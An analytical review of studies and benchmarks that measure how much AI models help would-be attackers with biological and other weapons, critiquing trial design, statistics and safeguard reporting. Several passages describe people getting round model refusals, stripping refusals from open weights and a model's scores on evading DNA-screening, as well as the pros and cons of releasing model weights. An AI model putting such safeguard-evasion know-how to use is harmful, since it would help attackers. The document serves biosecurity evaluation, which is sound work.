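Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) is a standard source for the view that the need for such skill has historically been one of the main obstacles to biological weapons, and Zhang and colleagues cite it for that point. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that untrained people often fail for lack of skill rather than lack of knowledge. If they are right, a chatbot could answer every question correctly and a beginner using it could still be unable to do the laboratory work.

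In a 2025 paper for RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that safety assessments wrongly assume weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, when written instructions can convey the steps that matter. They cited people who had done complex technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian extremist who made explosives for his 2011 attack. They also reported that three models available in 2024 could accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure.

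Neither piece of evidence settles the question. Making explosives requires different skills from keeping cells alive, and Brent and McKelvey assessed the quality of the models' guidance but did not have beginners follow it in a laboratory. Their claim that the guidance can be written down is much better supported than their claim that a beginner could then follow it successfully.

The results from Hong and colleagues don't fit either account neatly. The planners had expected growing cells to be difficult, because scientists usually learn sterile technique and visual judgement from a mentor. Yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. This favours Brent and McKelvey's account, although participants may have learned partly from videos, which may make it easy to demonstrate a skill that text can't convey. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above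 any single model.

The DNA task was much harder than expected, and part of the difficulty was knowing which DNA fragments and materials to choose. Participants could have learned this from a correct written answer, but the models often got it wrong. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than everyone else but asked for the right ones about as often. Better models could therefore remove an obstacle on this task without teaching anyone manual skill, so the summer 2025 result may soon be out of date.

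The VCT is less direct evidence in this dispute than its reputation suggests. SecureBio calls it a test of tacit knowledge, and many of its questions rely on experience that textbooks leave out. But before a problem becomes a VCT question, an expert has already noticed what matters and described or photographed it, which a beginner in the laboratory has to do alone. Hong and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and the results of their trial, which is that the questions use experts' vocabulary, while a novice may not know what to ask next or recognise a wrong answer. If so, VCT scores would be a better guide to how much a model helps trained scientists than to how much it helps the beginners described in many threat models.

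### What a trial with newer models would settle

When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it combined question benchmarks with tasks that the model carried out on a computer and with long conversations led by its own scientists. It describes each method as showing a different facet of biological risk, and it doesn't present benchmarks as proof of danger. The scientists found that the model still needed human input because its judgement was limited, which its question scores would not have shown.

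On this view, there are four kinds of test: benchmarks, tasks that a model performs itself, studies of people using models at a computer, and studies of people using models in a laboratory. Each comes closer than the last to what evaluators want to know, but is also slower and more expensive. Benchmarks make it practical to compare many models and track them over time. Justen ran 27 models through eight benchmarks, ten times each, while Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks of laboratory time for a single comparison. SecureBio now publishes its scores on a public dashboard covering more than three years and nine companies, so readers can see when a new model departs from the trend.

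This defence is a good reason to keep running benchmarks but a weaker reason to base decisions on them, because nobody has established how strongly higher scores correlate with success in the laboratory. The trials so far can't show this. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely among models, so they could not compare people using stronger models with people using weaker ones. They did find that participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

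No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public yet. To test whether scores predict results, such a trial would need three groups: one with only the internet, one with the models that Hong and colleagues used, and one with current models. If the group with current models clearly did best, that would be some evidence that practical help rises with benchmark scores. If both model groups did about as well as the internet group, and the trial was large enough to detect a doubling in success, the case for treating VCT scores as a warning about beginners would be much weaker.

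At the completion rates from 2025, a trial would need three groups of 320, or 960 people. Choosing a stage that 30 percent of the internet group could reach would cut the total to about 120, but that would be enough only to detect a doubling of the internet group's rate. Comparing two generations of models would take more people if the difference between them was small. Even a clear null result from a large trial would apply only to beginners who already had a laboratory.

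Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues held their last session in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that nobody can run a laboratory trial for every release. They propose a large trial, perhaps run by several institutions together, to find the exact points at which a model gets people past an obstacle. Evaluators would then rebuild those moments as test items, with the video, speech and text that a confused beginner would give a model, and run them on each new release. These items still wouldn't test whether a beginner could physically do the work, but their writers would know from observation which answers had made a difference in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues also want longer tests of people working with models, alongside the usual benchmarks.

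## How the choice of attacker, weapon and steps changes the result

Most of the trials described so far tested beginners on biology, so they can't show whether the same model would help someone with a different kind of weapon, or how much it would help a trained scientist. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tested one unreleased model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only radiological plans met the researchers' rule for material uplift, and biological plans showed the least uplift.

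### One model, four kinds of weapon

Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable "red teams", apparently of one person each. They wanted participants who knew a little science, so those in the biology part needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology but could not hold a degree in the field. Each person played a fictional attacker and wrote a plan in a six-hour session, but nobody carried out any part of a plan.

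Each weapon domain had three groups, with 35 to 49 people in each.

| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Writes a plan with a search engine | Revises it with the model |
| Control | Writes a plan with a search engine | Does not take part |
| Model from the start | Writes a plan with the model | Does not take part |

This design measures two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the help a model gives in making a plan from scratch. The researchers estimated it by comparing the plans of people who had the model from the start with the first-day plans of everyone else. Revisionist uplift is the help a model gives in improving an existing plan, which they estimated by comparing the crossover group's first-day and second-day plans. A model might do well at one and badly at the other, because someone starting from scratch may mainly need structure, while someone with a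 draft needs the mistakes pointed out.

At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist or criminal operations graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Staff first removed giveaways, such as remarks about what the chatbot had said. The technical experts scored each stage from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for completeness, and estimated its chance of success. Both groups estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

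An increase on one of these measures counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and was at least 10 percent of the measure's range (1 point on a scale from 0 to 10, or 10 percentage points on an estimated probability). Both conditions had to hold for plans written from scratch and for revised plans.

Requiring material uplift both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans makes a false alarm unlikely, but it can also hide a real effect. Suppose a model raises average completeness from 4 to 6 in plans written from scratch, but only from 4 to 4.5 in revised plans. The study would report no material uplift, even though people starting from scratch did much better. An attacker needs only one kind of help, so a developer more worried about missing a danger than about a false alarm could apply safeguards if either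 comparison showed material uplift.

Another weakness is that any improvement in the revised plans could have come partly from extra time. The crossover group had both the model and four more hours on the second day, and no group revised its plans with only a search engine. A fourth group that revised without the model would have separated the two effects.

### What a study of biology alone would have missed

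The table gives the main results. The last two columns come from a separate test of reliability. That test compares the experts' average estimate of how likely a plan was to deliver the weapon (or, for nuclear plans, the stolen material) with a threshold taken from past cases.

| Weapon | Material uplift | Model-assisted work rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
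| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

After the radiological result, Amazon added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it. A study of biology alone would have found the weakest uplift of the four and given Amazon no reason to make these changes. Eight of the ten earlier studies that Gupta and colleagues list for comparison covered only biology, and a ninth covered mainly biology.

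A test that measured only the quality of the model's instructions would instead have overstated its uplift for chemical weapons. The share of expert-level ratings passed the 10 percent threshold in all four domains and was highest for chemical weapons. Yet the model produced no material uplift there, although it improved the operational side of some revised plans.

The study used only one scenario for each domain, so the differences between domains don't necessarily come from the weapons themselves. The nuclear participants needed no scientific education, had a fictional budget of $75,000 instead of $7,500, and planned to smuggle material rather than build a bomb. The biological scenario involved one bacterium and aimed at 100 or more serious infections at a public event. Pannu and colleagues rank harms by how far they can spread, so this scenario would give them little reassurance about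 pandemic viruses, which the study didn't test. They might also consider the radiological finding less urgent than a much smaller uplift in work on transmissible viruses.

The reliability thresholds also complicate the comparison because they differ by weapon. Each comes from the share of known plots in which the attackers used the weapon, which was 214 of 387 for chemical weapons but only 3 of 42 for radiological ones. A chemical plan therefore had to look far more promising than a radiological plan to cause concern. If the radiological threshold had applied to both, the chemical plans would have exceeded it too. The test also doesn't compare these plans with plans written without the model, so exceeding the threshold doesn't show that the model helped.

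### Where the study's table and text disagree

The group sizes in the results table add up to 531, not 527. A difference of four people hardly matters, but other discrepancies affect how to interpret the findings.

A note under the table gives 70 percent as the threshold for reliability, but the text gives it as the threshold for a different test, which measures how often the model gave technical instructions at all. The note must be wrong, because the table marks radiological weapons as having exceeded the threshold even though no domain came near 70 percent for reliability.

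The radiological finding is harder to confirm. The table marks it as material uplift, which requires improvement in both revised plans and plans written from scratch. But the text reports significant uplift only for plans written from scratch, and the recommendations mention only that kind. The text also reports that the two comparisons moved significantly in opposite directions in at least one domain, which it doesn't name. Readers can be fairly confident that the model helped people write radiological plans from scratch, but they have less reason to believe that the result met both requirements for material uplift.

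An appendix calls the study a randomised trial. The methods section says the researchers tried to balance the groups by experience with chatbots but doesn't say whether they assigned people at random. If they didn't, the groups may have differed in other ways from the start.

The study lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78, but reports 67 in total. The totals differ because the 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts were largely the same people.

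### The steps that participants never had to take

Each threat chain in the study begins with choosing a domain, an agent and a target. Participants instead received the weapon and the target, and began by planning how to get materials. This made their plans easier to compare, but meant that the study couldn't detect help in choosing the weapon or the target.

Help with choosing an agent could matter a great deal. Suppose a beginner working alone picks an agent that he has a 1 in 100 chance of producing, and a model steers him to one that he has a 5 in 100 chance of producing. The model has raised his chance of success fivefold, even if it does nothing else. A study that assigns everyone the same agent would record none of this uplift. It could also miss the opposite effect, in which a model encourages someone to try an agent that is much too difficult for him.

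Some of the same Nemesys researchers had already helped build a test that covers these choices, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, which is a set of open-ended requests about bacterial weapons. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for it. The benchmark is meant to fix three problems with earlier ones: they used scattered questions that didn't add up to any particular task, took little account of differences in attackers' skill, and left out steps that aren't strictly biological, such as avoiding the police.

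A benchmark whose questions are scattered across many tasks can make a model look safer than it is. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of a model that fails 75 percent of a benchmark's questions on practical skill. If the 25 percent it answers correctly cover one weapons task fairly completely, the low score understates the danger.

Ten experts divided a bacterial attack into 9 categories and 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training then wrote questions that an attacker might ask about each task, and 1,361 passed the first review. By the published counts, 405 of them, or almost 30 percent, concern the decision to seek a biological weapon, the choice of a target or the choice of an agent. The Amazon study fixed all three for its participants in advance.

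The researchers later reduced the set to 1,010 requests that an ordinary web search can't easily answer. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) used the set to test an unnamed, openly available model. They also point out that most earlier benchmarks check whether an answer is right, not whether it adds anything to what a search would find, and that many replace dangerous bacteria with harmless ones, although a model may have learned quite different things about each.

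The model refused only about 8 percent of the requests. Fifteen experts graded the answers and found them accurate (7.3 out of 10 on average) but often incomplete (4.8). On a combined danger score, about 10 percent of the answers exceeded the lower of two thresholds, and 1.6 percent exceeded the higher one. The share above the lower threshold ranged from 3.4 percent for avoiding detection to 19.4 percent for choosing a target. The percentages imply only about 62 answers on choosing a target, so roughly a dozen exceeded that threshold, and Ackerman and colleagues see no drastic differences between categories. Still, the Amazon study left out choosing a target, the step with the highest share.

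Some of the category figures are unreliable. One measure counts an answer if experts judged it hazardous or if it was both accurate and complete. On this measure, 47.6 percent of all answers met the lower threshold, but the figure for each of the nine categories is above 75 percent. An overall average can't be lower than the figure for every category, so at least one set of numbers is wrong.

The benchmark is also narrow in scope. It covers only bacteria and excludes questions that would apply to any kind of terrorism, so it can miss general help with secrecy or logistics. It also has no comparison group. Its evidence of uplift is that its requests are hard to answer by search, which is weaker evidence than a trial in which some people have only a search engine.

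### What changes when the attacker has a doctorate

Anthropic assesses its models against two kinds of attacker. One has a basic technical background and wants to make a known weapon. The other is a team with expert support that wants to make a new one, capable of far more damage than COVID-19. According to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, the company applied strong filters because of the less skilled attacker but concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for the expert team.

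Part of the evidence came from a trial in which PhD-level biologists with no experience of weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for making a known virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible mistakes, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the Mythos group also wrote significantly better protocols than six people who had only the internet.

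A secondary review reports average scores of 0.64 with Mythos and 0.37 with the internet alone. The written results in the system card omit both scores and the number of critical mistakes the internet group made, so the size of the difference is uncertain, as it would be anyway with only six people for comparison. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best one still had two critical mistakes, and Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical mistakes would be notable.

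In another trial, ten biologists at the same level used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The system card describes no comparison group for this trial.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, to work with the model on similar scenarios. Most of them produced plans they thought had only narrow gaps. Anthropic accepts that experts can find credible routes to catastrophe without the model, so these plans may not be due to its help. When the specialists rated that help from 0 to 4, the median was 2, meaning it saved them meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4.

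Testing the same model therefore gives different results depending on who uses it. A biologist without weapons expertise ends up with a better protocol that would still fail, while a specialist reaches a workable plan sooner. Several specialists thought the model helped most in the fields they knew least about, although one warned that people are also less likely to notice errors in those fields.

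In OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, access to the model raised the accuracy of biology PhDs' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and that of students' answers by 0.25 points. Neither increase was statistically significant, so the difference is only weak evidence that people with more training gain more.

By June 2026, the conclusion about expert teams was less certain. Anthropic still judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, agrees that this version probably falls short of the threshold, but notes that the finding may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons.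 It also notes that Anthropic reported no independent check of its chemical and biological findings.

All of these tests end with a written answer or plan. No public laboratory trial appears to have measured how much a model helps trained biologists, though they are most likely to be able to use its advice.

### Why a test on beginners may warn too late

A beginner has to get past many obstacles, so help with one of them may not show up in the final result. Suppose an attack has four practical steps and one design step, and a new model helps only with design. The figures below are invented.

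| | Trained biologist | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at each practical step | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of success at the design step, without the model | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of success at the design step, with the model | 50% | 50% |
| Complete successes per 100 people, without the model | 6.6 | 0.003 |
| Complete successes per 100 people, with the model | 33 | 0.08 |

The model multiplies the beginner's chance of complete success by 25 and the biologist's by only 5. But a trial with 100 beginners in each group would almost certainly produce no complete successes in either, and the developer might conclude that the model doesn't help. The same trial with biologists would reveal the danger. Researchers could also detect the effect among beginners by scoring the design step separately, as Hong and colleagues did with the individual steps of their laboratory trial.

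Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for leaving experts out. They say experts already know enough to plan or carry out an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect. That would be a problem if the study compared experts who had the model with beginners who didn't. If experts are in both groups, their existing knowledge raises both scores and more likely reduces how much the model can add. The second reason is that most companies' safety policies focus on whether a model enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a threat. This is a fair reason for a company to test beginners, but the result doesn't show how much the model would help anyone else.

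There are also good reasons to keep testing people with little skill. Ackerman and colleagues argue that such people are more likely than highly capable attackers to attempt a biological attack, have more to gain from a model, and can still do substantial harm. Beginners also greatly outnumber virologists. A developer can therefore learn more from a trial with beginners about how many new attackers a model could create, though a trial with experts is more likely to give an early warning. Such a warning doesn't prove that beginners will soon be able to do the same, since the practical steps may keep stopping them for years.

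### When an agent operates the specialist's tools

The line between beginner and expert is less clear when a model can run specialised software for its user, such as tools that design proteins or predict how a virus might change. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents based on seven leading models could run such software.

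The agents were good at matching a tool to a function, such as designing a protein, and many scored close to 80 percent. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario and they had to work out what kind of tool was needed. Refusals, which were common among models whose weights aren't public, caused some of the drop, but models that answered nearly every question also did worse.

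Lee and colleagues then had the agents operate two published tools on simple tasks, including the redesign of a harmless fluorescent protein. The agents often succeeded, but most were inconsistent, and success depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandled data or trouble working without supervision. Giving an agent more biological detail helped only sometimes. An expert user may therefore have less of an advantage over a beginner than one would expect, at least on tasks like these.

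The study shows that agents can get started with such tools, but it does not show that they can design a weapon with them. Lee and colleagues recommend more targeted tests of design ability, and *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) attempts one. It draws eight categories of biological risk from treaties and government policies, and measures how much giving agents design tools adds to the danger. Its creators chose tasks they consider hazardous, so the results may need less interpretation than results on a fluorescent protein, but the test requires more care.

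Tests of single steps don't show whether an agent could get through all of them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for agents in biology, recommends choosing tasks that correspond to the steps of a route to harm, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole route. This is harder than multiplying the scores. If an agent succeeds at each of five steps 60 percent of the time, and success at one step has no bearing on the next, its chance of completing all five is

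0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent. But if the same attempts tend to succeed at every step, because the agent either understands the problem or doesn't, the chance could be as high as 60 percent. Evaluators can find out which is closer to the truth only by having the agent work through several linked steps, using the output of one in the next.

### How to report that a test found nothing

Gupta and colleagues want evaluators to define the participants, weapons and steps before a study begins. These definitions can also keep readers from overinterpreting a negative result. The table applies them to the study's own finding of no material uplift in biology.

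| Choice | What the study tested | What the finding leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | People with some college biology, each working alone | Help for trained biologists, or for teams |
| Weapon | One bacterium, with a goal of at least 100 serious infections | Viruses, toxins and anything that could cause a pandemic |
| Steps | Written plans, from getting materials to carrying out the attack | Choosing the agent and target; any work in a laboratory |
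| Time | One six-hour session, and four more hours for those who revised | Help that builds up over weeks or months |

A developer could then report that people with some college biology, when given an agent and a target, did not write materially better plans for one bacterial attack with the model than with a search engine. This claim is much narrower than "the model provides no biological uplift", but it matches what the study tested. Reporting the result this way also makes it easier to choose the next test. A developer whose users include many virologists would look at the first row of the table, and one about to connect its model to design software would want to add a row for tools.

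The report should also give the estimated change on each measure, with its margin of error, separately for new and revised plans. Under the Amazon study's rule, "no material uplift" could describe a model that had no effect, one that raised scores by 8 percent of the range, or one that helped a great deal with new plans but hardly at all with revisions. The estimates would let readers tell these cases apart, and readers who worry more about missed dangers than about false alarms could apply a stricter rule to the same data.

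## How the comparison and the safeguards change the result

A trial's chance of finding uplift also depends on what resources the comparison group had and on whether the model would answer. Peppin and colleagues counted two trials published in early 2024, one by RAND and one by OpenAI, as evidence that the chatbots of the time gave little help beyond what the internet provided. Neither trial found a statistically significant effect. But the two results mean different things, because RAND's teams used models that often refused to help, while OpenAI gave its experts a version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly.

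### What RAND's teams could get from their chatbots

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams play attackers and write plans for a biological attack in the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The main comparison covered 12 teams of three, who worked on four scenarios with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and a model called LLM B.

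Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological score (B) and the operational score (O) into a single measure:

viability = √(B × O)

Under this formula, a high score in one area can't fully make up for a low score in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

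Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, and no plan came close to being workable. If the models had no effect, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 64 percent of the time. The published scores imply a 95 percent interval for the models' effect that runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the trial can't rule out a modest improvement.

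Mouton and colleagues concluded that existing models were not capable of helping plan a biological attack. But LLM A's result may instead be due to its refusals. In the chat logs, it refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. One team said it "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B answered more readily, but its teams scored 0.56 points below the internet-only teams, perhaps because they had to check its answers or failed to check them. One of the teams most satisfied with LLM B wrote the worst of the 12 plans.

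The three extra teams could all use a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots, and they came last and third from last. The third team, made up of people skilled at getting round safeguards, came first. Judging by the logs, it did well on biology mainly because it read the scientific literature carefully, so its result may not mean that the model's refusals had been hiding a dangerous ability. Also, only four experts graded its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

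The trial therefore shows roughly what teams gained from two chatbots with their refusals in place, but it provides much less evidence about what the same chatbots could have contributed without those refusals.

### Why OpenAI's experts and students had different tests

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage from ideation to release. Each task involved a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn a complete route to a weapon.

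The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse risky questions. OpenAI limited that version to vetted experts at a supervised site, so the students used the standard one.

| | RAND's main comparison | OpenAI's experts | OpenAI's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 teams of three | 50 individuals | 50 individuals |
| Time per person | Up to 80 hours | Up to 5 hours | Up to 5 hours |
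| Model | Two models with refusals | GPT-4 without refusals | Standard GPT-4 |
| Product | One complete plan | Five separate answers | Five separate answers |
| Change with a model | 0.22 lower out of 9 | 0.88 higher out of 10 for accuracy | 0.25 higher out of 10 for accuracy |

The experts used an unrestricted model and the students used the standard one, which makes the gap between the groups harder to interpret. The experts may have gained more because they asked better questions, or because their model answered more of them. OpenAI saw students spend considerable time trying to get round the safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10 percent of student conversations and 1 percent of expert ones. A check by GPT-4 found a smaller gap, with refusals or technical errors in 28 student responses and 17 expert ones. To separate the effect of training from that of the safeguards,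 OpenAI would have had to give some students the unrestricted model and some experts the standard one.

OpenAI tested many tasks and measures, so it used a stricter threshold for significance. With ten tests, for example, the usual correction lowers the threshold for each result from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. OpenAI notes that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only the total score. Choosing that test after seeing the results would be bad practice. But OpenAI also argues that standard statistical methods mostly guard against false alarms, while in a test for dangerous abilities, missing a danger may be far worse. An evaluator can address both concerns by naming one main outcome in advance, as Hong and colleagues later did.

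OpenAI suggests that its conclusion may have differed from RAND's partly because it used an unrestricted model, a larger sample, different scoring, shorter tasks, and individuals instead of teams. Since all of these changed at once, nobody can tell which mattered most.

OpenAI also found that dangerous information, including step-by-step methods, was easier to find online than it had expected, which left less for GPT-4 to add. It disqualified anyone in the internet-only group who used generative AI, including the AI features of search engines. If an evaluator drops that rule today because so many people use AI search, the test measures only what the new model adds to AI search.

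In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached a much more worrying conclusion than Mouton and colleagues did in their 2024 trial, but the two findings don't directly contradict each other. Brent and McKelvey asked whether models could supply the guidance, while Mouton and colleagues asked whether teams with a model wrote better plans than teams with a search engine.

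### Beam against another open model

Reflection AI used a different comparison in its human trial of Beam. Twenty people without a scientific or technical education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another model whose weights anyone can download. The participants didn't know which model they had, and they had to rely on it alone, without internet access.

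A specialist scored the plans. The 14 items in the scoring guide made up 80 percent of the score, and progress through the required sequence made up the other 20 percent. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi K3 group 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.1.

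Reflection AI sees slight evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3. The evidence is very slight, because if the two models were equally helpful, three non-zero scores would favour Beam at least this much half the time.

The trial is relevant to marginal risk because Kimi K3 was already available. If Beam gives beginners no more help than Kimi K3 does, a beginner who could have used Kimi K3 gains nothing from Beam's release. But a trial with ten people in each group is too small to establish that Beam gives no more help. Even if none of the ten Beam users can write a good plan, as many as 26 percent of all beginners might be able to write one with Beam.

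Reflection AI also concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support this, because measuring uplift requires a comparison with people who had no model. An internet-only group might have averaged zero, in which case Kimi K3 may have helped one or two people a great deal. If that group had averaged 10 instead, both groups in the trial would have done better with a search engine. The zero medians don't rule out uplift either, because the main concern with attacks is the rare person who succeeds, and a median can hide that person.

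Refusals also complicate the comparison. Beam's users may have scored lower because it had less relevant knowledge or because it refused to help. Reflection AI mentions no attempt to remove refusals in its description of the trial, and Beam refuses dangerous requests on BioTIER far more often than Kimi K3 does. Only a lack of knowledge would offer much lasting protection in a model that people can download and alter, because they could remove its refusals.

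### Above the experts, but rated "Limited"

Beam's scores on question benchmarks look alarming or ordinary depending on what they are compared with. The table gives its accuracy on four tests and its rank among the 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI compared.

| Test | Beam | Expert reference | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
| Advanced biology research problems | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
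| VCT, text-only questions | 52% | 21.1% | Tied for 3rd |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 31% | 1st |

The pathogen test covers practical work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Every model beat the expert reference, with scores from 48.3 to 61 percent. Beam scored highest, at almost twice the reference, but the top five models were within one percentage point of each other.

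Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited". Under its safety framework, this means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence or expand the threats that exist with comparable open-weight models. A model can therefore outscore experts by 30 points and still be rated "Limited" if comparable models scored as high, so the rating gives little information about how dangerous these models are as a group.

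Reflection AI also considered agentic tasks and the practical barriers to an attack. Beam came 11th of 13 on each of two tasks that involved designing DNA orders. On the task that tested whether it could evade suppliers' screening, it averaged 27.9 percent across all its attempts. Counting only the best of three attempts raised its score to 51.6 percent, which would have placed it fifth. An attacker can run a model repeatedly, so the average may understate the risk, although the attacker would still have to recognise the best attempt.

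### How small increases add up

Comparing each release with the latest models can let risk accumulate. Suppose that every new model helps attackers 5 percent more than the one before, and that developers treat an increase of 5 percent as immaterial. After ten releases, the total is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

or about 63 percent above the starting point, although every release passed. If developers instead allowed no more than 20 percent above a fixed reference, the fourth release would fail.

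A fixed reference also makes the change much easier to detect. Suppose 30 percent of beginners can complete a laboratory stage, and a new model raises this by 5 percent, to 31.5 percent. Detecting that increase would take almost 15,000 people in each group, according to the sample-size formula used for the laboratory trials. After ten such increases, the rate would be about 49 percent, and roughly 100 people per group would be enough to detect the difference from 30 percent. Evaluators who compare only neighbouring releases may never run a trial large enough to detect any of the increases.

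The illustration assumes that each release helps attackers more than anything before it. A model that only matches existing ones doesn't add a step. Beam may be one of these, but its trial was too small to show it.

Several companies had already written a version of this reasoning into their safety policies by August 2025. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, quotes the clauses. Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them, because the extra risk from Anthropic would then be small. OpenAI's policy allowed a similar change, but only if the company publicly acknowledged it, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stayed more protective than the competitor. These conditions slow a race to the bottom, but the least careful developer could still influence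 how much protection the others provide.

### What withholding one model would achieve

Reflection AI can reply that withholding Beam would have changed very little. Someone denied Beam could have downloaded GLM-5.2, which scored 0.3 percentage points lower on the pathogen test. Stein-Perlman makes a similar point about models that companies host, arguing that a developer only has to avoid giving more help than open, poorly protected or stolen models already provide.

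This is a good argument about one developer's decision if the other models really are equal, but it works less well for the group. The developer of any of the 13 models could truthfully say that its release made no difference because the others were available, yet attackers would have none of them if every developer had held back. A government that sets rules for everyone therefore needs to know how the risk has changed since a fixed date. A developer deciding about a single model also needs to compare it with its current rivals. The argument doesn't justify being the first to release a clearly more dangerous model.

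Others accept that open release would do serious harm but doubt that people should fight it. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* guesses that open models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause perhaps 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Its author still thinks that open models reduce larger later dangers, especially loss of control over AI, by enough to outweigh those deaths. The author calls the estimate very uncertain and wouldn't actively advocate such releases. Anyone persuaded by this argument still needs an absolute measure of biological risk, because a finding that one model adds little risk beyond the previous one can't show whether the benefits of open release outweigh the total harm.

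### Why both kinds of result belong in one report

The same confusion arises when a developer reports tests only with safeguards or only without them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish both. A pre-mitigation test measures the capabilities of a model that doesn't refuse, while a post-mitigation test uses the model with its refusals and filters in place.

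In the trial of the invented biology assistant, 3 of 60 beginners completed the procedure with the internet alone, and 12 of 60 did so with the assistant's refusals switched off. Suppose a third group of 60 used the assistant with its safeguards on, and four succeeded. A company would report a U of about 1.3 if it published only this last result, and a U of 4 if it published only the unrestricted one. If it published both, readers could see that the safeguards prevented eight of the nine extra successes, and that the full effect could return if the safeguards failed.

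Safeguards could fail if someone finds a jailbreak, uses a company's fine-tuning service to train the refusals away, or steals the weights. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat the result with safeguards on as a lower limit on the harm an attacker could do. The result without safeguards approximates the worst case, but it can also be too low if evaluators fail to bring out everything the model can do.

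Their advice for each combination of results is roughly as follows.

| | Model reliably refuses | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to host or to publish the weights | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before the next, stronger model |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe to host with restrictions; keep the weights secret and secure | Not safe to release in any form until safeguards improve |

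Testing safeguards is useful even when the model is harmless, because it gives the developer a chance to find weaknesses before they could lead to harm. Finding a dangerous ability in a model doesn't show that a hosted service is unsafe if its safeguards prevent misuse.

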